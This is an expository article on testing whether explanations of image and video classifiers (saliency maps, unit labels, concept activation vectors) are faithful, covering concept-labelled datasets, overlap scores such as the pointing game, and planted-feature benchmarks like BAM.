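# Testing whether explanations of image and video classifiers are faithful, using concept-labelled datasets

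## What is tested, and what the labelled datasets contain

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that learns from examples to sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. A video classifier does the same with clips. Neither gives reasons for its output, so researchers have developed methods that produce explanations afterwards, such as a heatmap over the picture or a list of objects that counted towards the answer. These explanations can be wrong even when the classifier chooses the correct class.

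Suppose a scene classifier classifies a photograph as "bedroom", and an explanation method attributes this to the bed. The photograph comes from a dataset in which an annotator outlined every object, and one outline is labelled "bed". That label shows only that the photograph contains a bed. The classifier may have relied on the lamp, the curtains or the colour of the walls instead. The explanation would still match the label in that case, because most photographs of bedrooms contain a bed.

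Some published methods explain a classifier's prediction as a weighted sum of concepts, which are properties that people can name and label in an image. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues give an example that explains the prediction "bedroom" with 37 concepts. The method finds the weights by correlating the classifier's predictions with the labels. They point out that anyone who takes "bed" from this list as the reason for the prediction is "assuming (and hoping)" that the network first learned to recognise beds and then used them to recognise bedrooms.

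### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that the bedroom example conflates. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. They wrote about language-processing systems, but the distinction also applies to image and video classifiers, where faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually uses to reach its output.

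An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who sees a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022) quotes a definition by Camburu that distinguishes a faithful explanation from a correct argument for solving the task. "Because of the bed" is a good argument for calling a room a bedroom, and it is plausible because most people would give it, but that doesn't show that the network used the bed.

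An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap over text that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong, so the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. People who see these heatmaps would still get better at telling when to trust the model, because the sensible-looking ones go with correct answers.

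From this they draw two rules relevant to labelled datasets. Evaluators of faithfulness should not ask people to judge an explanation's quality, and they should not score it against human-provided "gold" labels. The reason for the second rule is that a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes. If a classifier mistakes a hospital ward for a bedroom, a label recording what a person would have noticed is a poor guide to what went wrong.

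The second rule is better read as forbidding only the use of human labels as an answer key for the explanation, since a stricter reading would seem to forbid most of what evaluators do with labelled images. A label can also describe the input, which lets an experimenter change the input in a controlled way and observe the classifier's output, without assuming anything about what the model ought to do.

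Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against a yes-or-no verdict on faithfulness. Because an explanation approximates the model and loses information, someone can always find an input where the two differ. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs.

### The explanations under test

A saliency map is a heatmap that scores each pixel or region by its importance to a single prediction. If the map is bright over the bed in a photograph classified as "bedroom", that should mean those pixels mattered for the prediction. Class activation mapping, a common method, weights each activation map from the network's last convolutional layer by how much it contributes to the class, adds them up and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

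Unit labels describe individual channels of a network's internal layers. Each channel, or unit, produces its own activation map over the image. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compares the regions where a unit responds most strongly with regions that people have outlined, and names the unit after the concept that fits best. It measures fit by intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. The resulting explanation has the form "unit 13 detects lamps".

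A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in a layer's activation space, where each image is a point whose coordinates are the layer's activations. To find the direction for "bed", a researcher typically trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of images with beds from those of images without. TCAV, the best-known method that uses CAVs, measures how often, across images of bedrooms, a small step along the "bed" direction would raise the model's score for "bedroom", so its result describes the class as a whole rather than any one image.

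Decompositions write a prediction as a sum of contributions from concepts. In the simplest version, which Ramaswamy and colleagues use as a baseline, the researcher fits a logistic regression

σ(b + Σ w_c x_c)

to the classifier's predictions for a class. Here x_c is 1 if annotators marked concept c in the image and 0 if they did not, w_c is the weight of that concept, b is a constant and σ squeezes the sum into a probability. A penalty on the size of the weights keeps the list of concepts short. The x's come from people and the target comes from the classifier's output; the network's internal workings appear nowhere in the equation. A large weight on "bed" therefore means that beds and "bedroom" predictions go together, which is the weak conclusion of the opening example over again. Another version, Interpretable Basis Decomposition, does go inside the network. It splits the prediction into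 a combination of concept vectors and a residual, the part that no concept in the set accounts for.

### The image datasets

All of these methods, or the tests of them, need images in which people have marked concepts. A probe dataset is a concept-labelled dataset that someone runs through a trained classifier to produce or score an explanation. The classifier was usually trained on different data, and changing the probe dataset can change the explanation substantially.

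| Dataset | Size | What the labels mark | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 | 1.8 million training images | One of 365 scene names per image | Web search, then yes/no answers from online workers |
| ADE20K | 25,210 images | Outlines of objects, background regions and parts (3,169 classes) | One expert annotator |
| Pascal (Context and Part) | 10,103 images | A class for every pixel (540 classes); outlines of body parts | Further annotation of an existing benchmark |
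| Broden | Images from five older datasets | 1,197 concepts, from colours to scenes | A merger of existing labels; software assigned the colours |
| CUB-200-2011 | 11,788 images of 200 bird species | 312 attributes, 15 part locations, one box around the bird | Online workers |
| Kinetics-400 | 306,245 clips of about 10 seconds | One of 400 human actions per clip | YouTube search and image classifiers, then online workers |
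| Something-Something V2 | 220,847 clips | One of 174 action templates, with the objects named | Workers who filmed the action on request |
| Moments in Time | About 1 million 3-second clips | One of 339 verbs per clip | Web search, then yes/no answers from online workers |

Places365 is mostly used to train the classifiers being explained. For *Places*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016) searched three image search engines for scene names, each combined with 696 common adjectives, and collected about 60 million candidate images. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, saw the definition of one scene at a time and answered yes or no for each image. In a second round, workers rejected 25.4% of the images accepted in the first. To add images to the smaller categories, the team used a neural network with 32% accuracy to propose more, which workers then checked.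 Because some scenes overlap, such as fields and forests, 53 pairs of categories needed an extra round in which workers chose between the two. Each image has a single scene name, and objects such as beds are not labelled.

Evaluators use ADE20K for beds. In *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016) had one expert outline and name everything in each image, including parts (a knob on a door) and parts of parts. An average image contains 19.5 separate objects. When the same annotator redid 61 images six months later, 82.4% of pixels got the same label. The rest divided about equally between sloppy or different outlines, different names for the same thing ("car" and "truck") and objects outlined in only one of the two rounds. A few difficult images account for much of the disagreement. On a sample of 20 images, two outside annotators disagreed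 with the expert on 58.5% and 75% of pixels, and the one with the lower figure did so mostly by leaving objects out. Even a saliency map that matched an object's true extent exactly would therefore lose points against the expert's masks, and it would lose more against masks from less careful annotators.

In this literature, "Pascal" means extra labels on the images of Pascal VOC 2010, an older benchmark for finding 20 kinds of object. In *The Role of Context for Object Detection and Semantic Segmentation*, Mottaghi, Chen and colleagues gave every pixel of 10,103 images one of 540 classes, from cups and keyboards to shapeless regions such as sky. *Detect What You Can* (2014) added outlines of body parts for six kinds of animal.

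Bau and colleagues built Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled", by merging ADE20K, both sets of Pascal labels, a dataset of materials (OpenSurfaces) and one of textures (the Describable Textures Dataset). They reduced the labels to ordinary English words, merged synonyms and ignored positions, so that a pixel which Pascal-Part assigns to a "left front cat leg" counts in Broden as "cat", as "leg" and, if the cat is black, as "black". They kept only labels with at least ten sample images. The categories are uneven:

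- 584 objects, with 491 sample images each on average
- 468 scenes, with 38
- 234 parts, with 854
- 47 textures, with 140
- 32 materials, with 1,703
- 11 colours, with 59,250

These counts add up to 1,376, although Bau and colleagues describe scoring each unit against 1,197 concepts, the source of the usual "roughly 1,200". *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the later and longer account of the method, explains that software, rather than people, assigned the colour labels to pixels, using a scheme based on human colour names.

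CUB-200-2011 covers one narrow domain, birds, in detail. This has made it a standard choice for concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts and then use them to predict the class. Wah, Branson and colleagues (*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*) collected photographs from Flickr and took their attributes, such as belly colour, from an online bird identification tool. Five workers clicked on each of 15 parts in every image, and the median click became the part's official location. Wah and colleagues warn that part locations and attributes contain more error and more personal judgement than the species labels.

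A test can be spoiled without anyone noticing if the network was trained on some of the test images. Caltech warns on the download page for its bird dataset that some of the images are also in ImageNet, on which many networks are first trained. A similar overlap is possible when networks trained on Places are tested on ADE20K, which took some of its images from Places.

### The video datasets

Video labels are coarser. The three large datasets label the action, but usually not where in the frame or when in the clip it happens.

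Kay, Carreira and colleagues (2017), in *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset*, searched YouTube for videos whose titles matched their list of actions. They ran image classifiers on single frames and cut ten-second clips around the strongest responses. Workers then watched each clip without sound and answered whether they could see a human performing the action; a clip needed three yes answers out of at most five. Using image classifiers to choose the clips matters for explanations because it favours clips in which one frame already looks like the action, so a video classifier can learn the appearance and ignore the movement. When a video classifier recognises an action from the background or the objects, researchers call this a scene shortcut.

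Carreira, Noland and colleagues (2019), in *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700 Human Action Dataset*, expanded Kinetics to 700 classes and about 650,000 clips, with at least 600 clips per class. But the dataset consists of links to YouTube, and some stop working over time. Smaira, Carreira and colleagues (2020), in *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700-2020 Human Action Dataset*, found that by October 2020 the smallest class in the 700-class edition had 532 clips left, and the smallest in the original 400-class edition, which started with at least 400 clips per class, had 303. They added clips to the 700-class edition so that every class had at least 700. Because the available clips change, two evaluators who both report results "on Kinetics" may well have used different ones.

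Something-Something reverses the procedure, with the label written before the clip is filmed. Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2017), in *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*, gave workers a template such as "Dropping [something] into [something]" and had them film it with any objects they liked. The first version had 108,499 clips. *On the effectiveness of task granularity for transfer learning* (Mahdisoltani, Fleet and colleagues, 2018) describes the second, which has roughly twice as many clips for the same 174 templates. Because the same action appears with thousands of different objects, the action is harder to guess from the objects. On this dataset, a standard image network given only the middle frame classified 13.29% of clips correctly, while Mahdisoltani and colleagues' video network reached about 50%.

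In Moments in Time, by contrast, movement added very little to accuracy, at least for the networks of the time. *Moments in Time Dataset* (Monfort, Andonian and colleagues, 2018) reports 27.16% for a network that classifies six still frames separately and averages the results, and 29.51% for the best single video network. Careless collection is not the reason. Monfort and colleagues cut the three-second clips at random from each source video to avoid the bias that a clip-selecting model introduces, and they required 75% of workers to agree on a training label and 85% on a validation or test label. However, the verbs are broad. "Opening" covers doors, eyes and flowers, and the agent need not be human. Some labels refer to things that can only be heard, such as clapping off screen, which a heatmap over the picture cannot correctly explain.

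One label per clip is also incomplete. Kay and colleagues mention clips of people texting while driving, which probably appear under only one of the two actions. *Multi-Moments in Time* (Monfort, Pan and colleagues, 2019) added labels to the three-second clips, bringing the total to 2.01 million labels for 1.02 million videos; more than half the videos got a second label. (It also marked where actions are visible in a set of single frames, for use in naming units.) A missing label therefore means different things in different datasets. An ADE20K image without the label "bed" probably contains no bed, but a Kinetics clip without the label "texting" may still show someone texting. If so, an evaluator who counts the clip as a negative example will mark a correct explanation wrong.

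Evaluators who need locations in video use annotations added to existing datasets. *Is an Object-Centric Video Representation Beneficial for Transfer?* (2022) lists several, including boxes around the objects in Something-Something V2. It also lists Action Genome, which has boxes for people and objects, and labels for the relations between them, in 10,000 videos. Something-Else re-divides the Something-Something clips so that no object appears in both training and validation.

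### Four uses of the labels

The most direct use of the labels is to score where an explanation points. The evaluator computes a saliency map for "bedroom" and measures how well it overlaps the labelled outline of the bed. This assumes that the classifier uses the bed, which is what is in doubt. If the classifier relies on the curtains, a faithful map will highlight the curtains and score low, while an unfaithful map that highlights any large object in the middle of the picture will score well. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies in full because this test treats the label as the correct explanation.

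Instead of guessing what the classifier uses, an experimenter can add content to the training images, arranged so that a classifier has to rely on it (or has no reason to), and then check whether explanations include it. Labels help because they show which images already contain an object and where its edges are, so it can be cut out and pasted into other images. This approach assumes that the network has learned the planted feature as intended and has not found another cue that works in its place. An explanation method that finds a crude planted feature may still miss the subtler cues that an ordinary classifier depends on.

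Labels can also be used to choose what to remove from an image. Given an outline of the bed, the evaluator can erase it and check whether the classifier still answers "bedroom". Zhou (2018), in *Interpretable Representation Learning for Visual Intelligence*, shows the reverse procedure, in which photographs of bedrooms and other scenes are reduced to simpler images that the classifier still assigns to the same scene. Whatever was removed was not needed for that answer. Unlike the label alone, this is evidence about the model, but only if the model reacts to the absence of the bed and not to the unnatural hole left by erasing it. Jacovi and Goldberg identify a further assumption behind such tests, that the parts of an input contribute independently. Beds and pillows probably do not. If either is enough for "bedroom", erasing one at a time changes nothing, and the evaluator wrongly concludes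 that neither mattered.

Finally, labels supply names for units or for directions in activation space. Naming single units assumes that the network stores a concept in one place. *Net2Vec* (2018) questions this assumption because a unit may need others to represent a concept fully, and may also respond to several concepts. The second is likely, since a layer usually has far fewer units than there are things to recognise in a complex scene. The names are also limited to the concepts labelled in Broden. As Bau and colleagues acknowledge, a unit that responds to something outside that set will score badly, however consistent it is. Even an accurate name doesn't answer the opening question, because a unit may respond to beds every time and still have no influence on whether the classifier outputs "bedroom".

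## Scoring explanations against annotated regions

The easiest of these tests to run compares a saliency map with an annotator's outline of an object. The pixels inside the outline form the object's mask. The evaluator needs only a trained classifier and labelled images, and doesn't have to retrain the classifier or edit the images.

### Three common scores

The pointing game uses only the brightest pixel of the map. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, count a hit if that pixel lies on any annotated object of the class in question and a miss otherwise. The accuracy for a class is

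hits / (hits + misses)

and the final score is the average over classes. They widened every annotated region by 15 pixels so that methods with very coarse maps could compete.

A method can do well in this game without using the classifier, so a pointing score means little without a simple baseline for comparison. Pointing at the centre of every picture scored 69.5% on Pascal VOC 2007 and 27.7% on COCO, whose scenes are more crowded. On the Pascal images, one published explanation method (layer-wise relevance propagation) scored 68.1% with one of the networks, slightly worse than the centre. Zhang and colleagues therefore also reported results on harder images, in which the object fills less than a quarter of the picture and another labelled class is present. On these images, pointing at the centre scored 42.6% for Pascal and 19.4% for COCO.

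A second score uses the whole map. Let E_i be the saliency of pixel i, with negative values set to zero, and let M be the mask. The share of saliency inside the mask is

Σ_{i in M} E_i / Σ_i E_i

*Score-CAM* (2019) measures the share of a map's saliency that falls inside the annotated object and calls this the energy-based pointing game. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) calls it relevance mass accuracy. A map with evenly spread saliency gets a score equal to the fraction of the image that the object fills, so a poor map can score well when the object is large.

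For the third score, the evaluator chooses a threshold, keeps the pixels above it as a region B, and computes the intersection over union:

|B ∩ M| / |B ∪ M|

The threshold matters a good deal. Zhang and colleagues set it to a multiple of the map's average value and tuned the multiple separately for each method; the best values ranged from 0 to 5. IoU also favours maps that cover the whole object, although a classifier may use only part of it, as Arras and colleagues point out. Zhang and colleagues' own method illustrates this, though their results don't show which of its two versions is more faithful. The contrastive version, which tends to highlight the most distinctive part of an object, scored highest in the pointing game. But when they drew boxes around the highlighted regions and required an IoU of at least 0.5, it failed on 57.0% of images, against 38.7% for the plain version.

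### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Most of the wolves in a classifier's training images appear in snow, and the classifier relies on snow to recognise them. In one photograph, painting over the snow lowers the "wolf" score from 0.95 to 0.20, while painting over the wolf lowers it only to 0.93. The photograph is divided into 100 equal cells, of which the wolf fills 20, snow 50 and trees 30. Each saliency map distributes 100 units of saliency across these cells.

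Map A is faithful. It puts 90 units on the snow, 8 on the wolf and 2 on the trees, spread evenly within each region. Map B comes from a method that doesn't use the classifier and always highlights a block of 24 cells in the middle of the picture. It puts 5 units on each of the four central cells and 4 on each of the other 20. Photographers tend to centre their subject, so the wolf fills the four central cells and 12 others in the block. The threshold for IoU is the average saliency, 1 unit per cell.

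| Score | Map A (faithful) | Map B (unfaithful) |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Miss | Hit |
| Share of saliency inside the wolf | 8/100 = 0.08 | 68/100 = 0.68 |
| IoU with the wolf | 0/70 = 0 | 16/28 = 0.57 |

All three scores prefer the wrong map, and an evaluator who trusted them would also conclude that the classifier looks at wolves.

Classifiers sometimes rely on an object's surroundings to recognise it. Arras and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers failed to recognise a cow on a beach and reported a herd of sheep in a green landscape that contained none. Zhang and colleagues list among their failures a map that highlights a faucet instead of a sink, which they attribute to the two often appearing together. If the network learned to recognise sinks by their faucets, that map is correct and the pointing game wrongly counts it as a miss.

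### Is the score about the map or the model?

Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, argue that such scores mainly measure the model. They trained a network to detect diseases in chest X-rays and explained its predictions with Grad-CAM, a form of class activation mapping that weights each activation map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map. They then fine-tuned two copies of the network, one with an added penalty for any difference between its saliency maps and masks drawn by radiologists, and the other with the same penalty but with the masks inverted.

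For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the mask in 11% of cases for the original network, 58% for the first copy and 3% for the second. All three networks detected the disease about equally well, with an AUC of 0.83 or 0.84 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). For an enlarged central chest region, the hit rates were 36%, 93% and 0%. The explanation method can't account for these differences, because it was Grad-CAM throughout. Baniecki and colleagues were responding to a benchmark study that had found low overlap on X-rays and concluded that saliency methods were unreliable. The overlap may instead have been low because the network wasn't using the diseased area.

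Their experiment supports a slightly weaker claim than the one they make. Fine-tuning may have taught the first copy to use the diseased area, in which case its maps stayed faithful and the score measured the model. Or it may have changed the maps while the network kept using the same evidence, in which case the score rose as the maps became less faithful. Baniecki and colleagues themselves note that people can alter a model's saliency maps without reducing its accuracy. Distinguishing the two possibilities would require removing the diseased area and checking whether the prediction changed. In either case, the score cannot rank explanation methods by faithfulness.

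In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) measured both overlap and the effect of removing pixels. They trained a brain tumour classifier with an extra objective that rewards Grad-CAM maps for moving with the image when it is flipped or cropped. Pointing accuracy rose from 27.24% to 36.02%, and the share of saliency inside the tumour rose from 11.17% to 18.01%. But of three tests that remove or restore pixels in order of saliency, one result got slightly better, one got slightly worse and one stayed the same. They used one architecture and one random seed, so these small differences could be noise. The classifier identified over 94% of pituitary tumours correctly, yet the brightest point of the map fell inside the tumour less than 13% of the time. Such maps could well be faithful, because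 earlier work had shown that tumour type in this dataset is predictable from things outside the tumour, such as which slice of the brain the scan shows.

Disagreement with a removal test doesn't prove that the pointing game is at fault, because removal tests also disagree with each other. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, compared eight explanation methods on ImageNet photographs. The two methods that ranked last in the pointing game ranked first in a test that deleted the most salient pixels and scored methods by how quickly the class score fell. But when the test started from an uninformative image and added the most salient pixels first, the top two methods were the same as in the pointing game.

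### Fidelity, plausibility and human ratings

A catalogue of explanation metrics from DFKI, a German AI research centre, classifies these comparisons by where the reference region comes from. A comparison measures fidelity, DFKI's term for faithfulness, if the process that generated the data determines the correct evidence, and plausibility if people supplied the region. Comparisons with object outlines like those in ADE20K therefore measure plausibility, even though nobody asked the annotators to explain a classification.

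DFKI adds that both comparisons assume a model that predicts correctly does so for the intended reason, an assumption that may be false even for synthetic data.

Plausibility can still be worth measuring. *ExSum* (2022) treats the pointing game as a measure of agreement with human expectations, and suggests that when two explanations are equally correct, the one that agrees more with those expectations is preferable because people will find it easier to understand. Recent papers often report plausibility and faithfulness separately. For example, *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports all three overlap scores under localisation and uses removal tests for faithfulness.

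Scores trained on human preferences measure plausibility more directly. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) describes PASTA, which is based on 633,000 human ratings of explanations. Raters answered questions such as whether an explanation matched how they would explain the predicted class. The researchers then trained a small network to predict the ratings from the explanation and the class label. The network does not check the explanation against how the classifier works, so it cannot detect a convincing but false explanation. When Kazmierczak and colleagues generated saliency maps only to maximise the network's score, the maps highlighted invented regions and left out others.

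### When the region must matter

Overlap does bear on faithfulness if something other than the annotation shows that the model depends on the region. Had painting over the wolf destroyed the prediction, and painting over the snow made no difference, Map A would have deserved its low score. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) applies this principle to models that answer questions about X-rays. The benchmark keeps an example only if editing the region that experts marked shows that this region drives the model's answer. A map that misses such a region has left out something the model uses. (Saliency elsewhere may still be correct, since the model can use other evidence as well.)

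Another approach is to build images in which only the annotated region could help the network. Arras and colleagues use computer-generated scenes of simple shapes on a plain grey surface, and a network that answers questions about them. If a question is about the colour of one object, that object is the relevant evidence, and a different question about the same image makes another object relevant. The background is the same in every image, so it provides no information about the answer.

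Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, go further and change the network so that some parts of the picture cannot affect the output. They start from an existing test, the grid pointing game, in which the evaluator arranges four photographs of different classes in a 2×2 grid. The score for one class is the share of positive saliency that falls in its own cell, so an evenly spread map scores 0.25. They use only photographs that the network classifies with at least 99% confidence on their own, so the evidence for each class probably lies in its own cell, but this isn't guaranteed. In one of their grids, features of one dog influence the network's output for another dog's breed, so a map that highlights both dogs may be right.

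In their stricter version, called DiFull, each cell passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, so the score for the top-left photograph cannot depend on the other three cells, whatever the network has learned. Rao and colleagues also put a second photograph of the same class in the bottom-right cell. A method that highlights this second photograph is definitely wrong, because the photograph has no connection to that score.

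Grad-CAM, applied as usual at the last convolutional layer, makes this error. It averages gradients over the whole grid to get one weight per activation map, so a map that responds to fur, for example, gets the same weight in both dog photographs. Methods that use gradients without this averaging were nearly perfect. Covering small patches one at a time was also nearly perfect. RISE, which covers the picture with random masks, did poorly because pixels in irrelevant cells get credit whenever they share a mask with relevant ones.

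A high score on DiFull is much weaker evidence than a low one. The gradient with respect to a disconnected cell is zero by construction, so gradient methods pass automatically. When Rao and colleagues applied the same methods to the input pixels on the ordinary grid, the methods spread their saliency almost evenly across the cells. The test also cannot judge where saliency falls within the correct cell, as they acknowledge, so a map that highlighted only the sky above the dog would get a full score.

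### Checking concept heatmaps on birds

Location also matters when an explanation is a list of named concepts, because a reader who learns that "grey leg" counted towards a prediction will assume that the network responded to a leg. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, test this assumption with the attributes and part locations in CUB-200-2011, the bird dataset.

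They examine post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which people build from a classifier that is already trained. Projecting an image onto the concept activation vectors for 112 concepts gives 112 concept values, and a final linear layer turns them into scores for 200 species. The importance of a concept for one prediction is its value multiplied by its weight in that layer. Aysel and colleagues propose three metrics:

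- The concept global importance metric compares a concept's weights across the species with the annotators' labels for those species, using cosine similarity. A score of 1 is perfect agreement.
- The concept existence metric is the fraction of the most important concepts for an image that the labels mark as present.
- The concept location metric is the fraction of those concepts whose heatmap covers the annotated position of the right body part. The heatmap is a sum of the last layer's activation maps, weighted by the concept activation vector, and only its brightest pixels count.

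The results were poor on all three measures. Global scores varied widely, and many were negative; "black eye colour" scored −0.63. The most important concept was present in 49.3% of test images, and in 55.4% of those the model classified correctly. For location, the brightest twelfth of the image contained the right body part 13.3% of the time, and the brightest half 59.0% of the time. Random pixels would achieve about 8.3% and 50%.

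The existence score can be hard to interpret because concept values can be negative, and a negative value times a negative weight gives a positive contribution. The absence of a white throat can therefore be a good reason for choosing a species with a black throat, but the metric counts "white throat" as an error. This may partly explain why the score rises to 84.3% when Aysel and colleagues rank concepts by value alone.

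The labels are also unreliable. The usual 112-concept version of CUB gives every image of a species the same labels, decided by majority vote. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that these labels agree with the original image-by-image annotations on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. The mismatches often occur because the part in question isn't visible.

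A low location score has the same two possible causes as a low overlap score. Saralajew and colleagues built models that compute each concept score from a single small patch of the image, so the source of the evidence is known without a saliency method. When trained on the species-level labels, these models often used the bird's head to predict concepts about its body, wings and tail. For such a model, a heatmap for "striped wing" that highlights the head would fail Aysel and colleagues' test, even though it correctly shows which region the model used and only the concept's name is misleading.

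Developers can raise these scores by training models on the annotated regions. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) reports that a model trained this way hit the right region 83.8% of the time for regions smaller than 1% of the image, compared with 38.8% to 52.1% for three other models. But given Baniecki and colleagues' experiment, a high hit rate from such training is not enough to show that the model's predictions depend on those regions. An evaluator would still need to cover the region and check that the concept's score falls.

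## Training classifiers whose important features are known

Evaluators can train a new classifier on images with planted features, so that they know in advance what a faithful explanation should include or leave out. With an existing classifier, they have to find out which features it uses before they can judge any explanation of it.

### Captions of varying reliability

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced TCAV, the method based on concept activation vectors, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To test it, they added a caption to the bottom of each photograph in a set showing zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They varied the fraction of wrong captions, called the noise level p. At p = 0, every photograph of a cab had the caption "cab", and at p = 0.3, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the correct caption in 30% of photographs. They trained four networks, each at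 a different noise level.

A network could learn this task from the picture, the caption or both. To find out which, Kim and colleagues tested each network on photographs without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network didn't need the caption. For cabs, the networks relied mainly on the picture at every level of caption noise, including zero. For cucumbers, some networks relied on the caption and others on the picture, and the picture mattered more as the captions became less reliable. The TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" followed the same pattern.

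The cab result shows that a network may not depend on a planted caption even when the caption is perfectly reliable. An evaluator who assumed that it did would have given a lower score to every explanation that correctly pointed to the cab. Testing without captions is also only an approximate check, because a network that can classify the picture alone may still use the caption when there is one.

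Kim and colleagues then asked 50 online workers to judge from saliency maps whether the picture or the caption mattered more to a network. The workers were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Comparing this result with TCAV's is not quite fair, because TCAV gives a number for each concept, whereas the workers had to read the maps by eye. Their accuracy may have been low because the maps were unfaithful, or because the maps were faithful but hard to read.

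### Objects pasted into scenes

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) replaced the human readers with numerical scores. Its benchmark, BAM, tests attribution methods, which assign importance to parts of the input; saliency maps are the most common kind. Yang and Kim cut objects out of photographs in COCO and pasted them into photographs from MiniPlaces, a small version of Places. They scaled each object to between a third and a half of the scene image and put it in a random position. They left out scenes that already contained an object from any of the classes they pasted in. The dataset has 100,000 images, 1,000 for each combination of 10 object classes (such as backpack, bird and dog) and 10 scene classes (such as bamboo forest, bedroom and corn field). The dataset, models and metrics are available as a Python package, *BAM*.

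Every image has an object label and a scene label, so the same images can train two classifiers. The object model learns to name the pasted object and the scene model learns to name the background. Yang and Kim checked what each one used by removing either the object or the scene:

| Test images | Object model | Scene model |
|---|---|---|
| Object pasted into scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object removed | 9.7% | 95.5% |
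| Scene replaced by grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |

Yang and Kim treat the object model's fall from 91.1% to 9.7% when the objects are removed as confirmation that it relies on them. Its 91.1% accuracy on the original images already shows this. Every object appears equally often in every scene, so the scene gives no clue to the object label, and no classifier could reach 91.1% without using the objects or score much above 10% once they are removed. The scene model's result is more informative, because that model could have learned to depend on the objects in some way, and the result shows that it didn't need them.

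These figures establish only relative importance. The objects matter much more to the object model than to the scene model, but a dog may still affect the scene model's output, if only because it covers parts of the scene that the model uses.

Yang and Kim also tried to vary importance gradually. They trained ten scene models, pasting dogs into every image of one scene class for the first model, two classes for the second, and so on up to all ten. Dogs identify the bamboo forest class if they appear only there, but are no help if they appear in every class. When Yang and Kim removed the dogs from the bamboo forests, accuracy fell by 14 to 21 percentage points for the six models with dogs in one to six classes, and changed by at most 2 points for the other four. They describe this as a general decline in importance, but it looks more like a single drop between the sixth and seventh models.

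### The three BAM metrics

All three metrics use the average saliency in the region that the pasted object covers. For a model f and an image x, let g(f, x) be this average, with the saliency map first scaled to run from 0 to 1. Let G(f) be the average of g(f, x) over the images that f classifies correctly.

The model contrast score compares two models on the same images:

MCS = G(f₁) − G(f₂)

Here f₁ is the model that relies more on the object. Suppose a method gives the pasted objects an average saliency of 0.60 for the object model and 0.15 for the scene model, so its score is 0.45. A method that only traces outlines might give 0.50 for both models and so score 0.

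The input dependence rate uses only the scene model. Because every object appears in every scene class, a pasted dog should matter less to this model than the scenery it covers. The rate is the share of correctly classified images in which g is lower with the object than without it.

The input independence rate compares two images that produce almost the same output. Yang and Kim start with the pixels of a dog and adjust them slightly until adding the dog to a scene leaves the model's scores for all classes nearly unchanged. If δ is this adjusted dog, the rate is the share of images for which

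|g(f, x + δ) − g(f, x)| / g(f, x) < t

They set t to 10% because they judged by eye that larger changes are visible in the map. This metric works with any model whose gradients are available and doesn't need the BAM dataset.

The following numbers are invented. They show the average saliency in the same region of four scenes, for one scene model:

| Scene | No dog | Ordinary dog | Counts for input dependence? | Adjusted dog | Counts for input independence? |
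|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | 0.40 | 0.15 | Yes | 0.42 (5% change) | Yes |
| Corn field | 0.35 | 0.20 | Yes | 0.70 (100%) | No |
| Bamboo forest | 0.50 | 0.30 | Yes | 0.48 (4%) | Yes |
| Bedroom | 0.30 | 0.45 | No | 0.45 (50%) | No |

The input dependence rate is 3/4, or 75%, and the input independence rate is 2/4, or 50%.

An evaluator needs more than one of these metrics, because a method that produces the same map for every image and every model gets a perfect input independence rate but scores 0 on the other two. Input independence also assumes that a dog which leaves the output unchanged plays no part in producing it, which is debatable. The adjusted dog may supply evidence that makes up for the scenery it disturbs, and a map that highlights the dog could then be right.

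Yang and Kim set no pass mark, so their results only rank the methods. TCAV had the highest model contrast score, and Grad-CAM came a close second. These two methods also tracked the fall in accuracy most closely in the experiment with ten scene models. Guided Backpropagation, which sharpens its maps by changing how gradients flow back through the network, showed the dog's outline no matter how little the dog mattered to the model.

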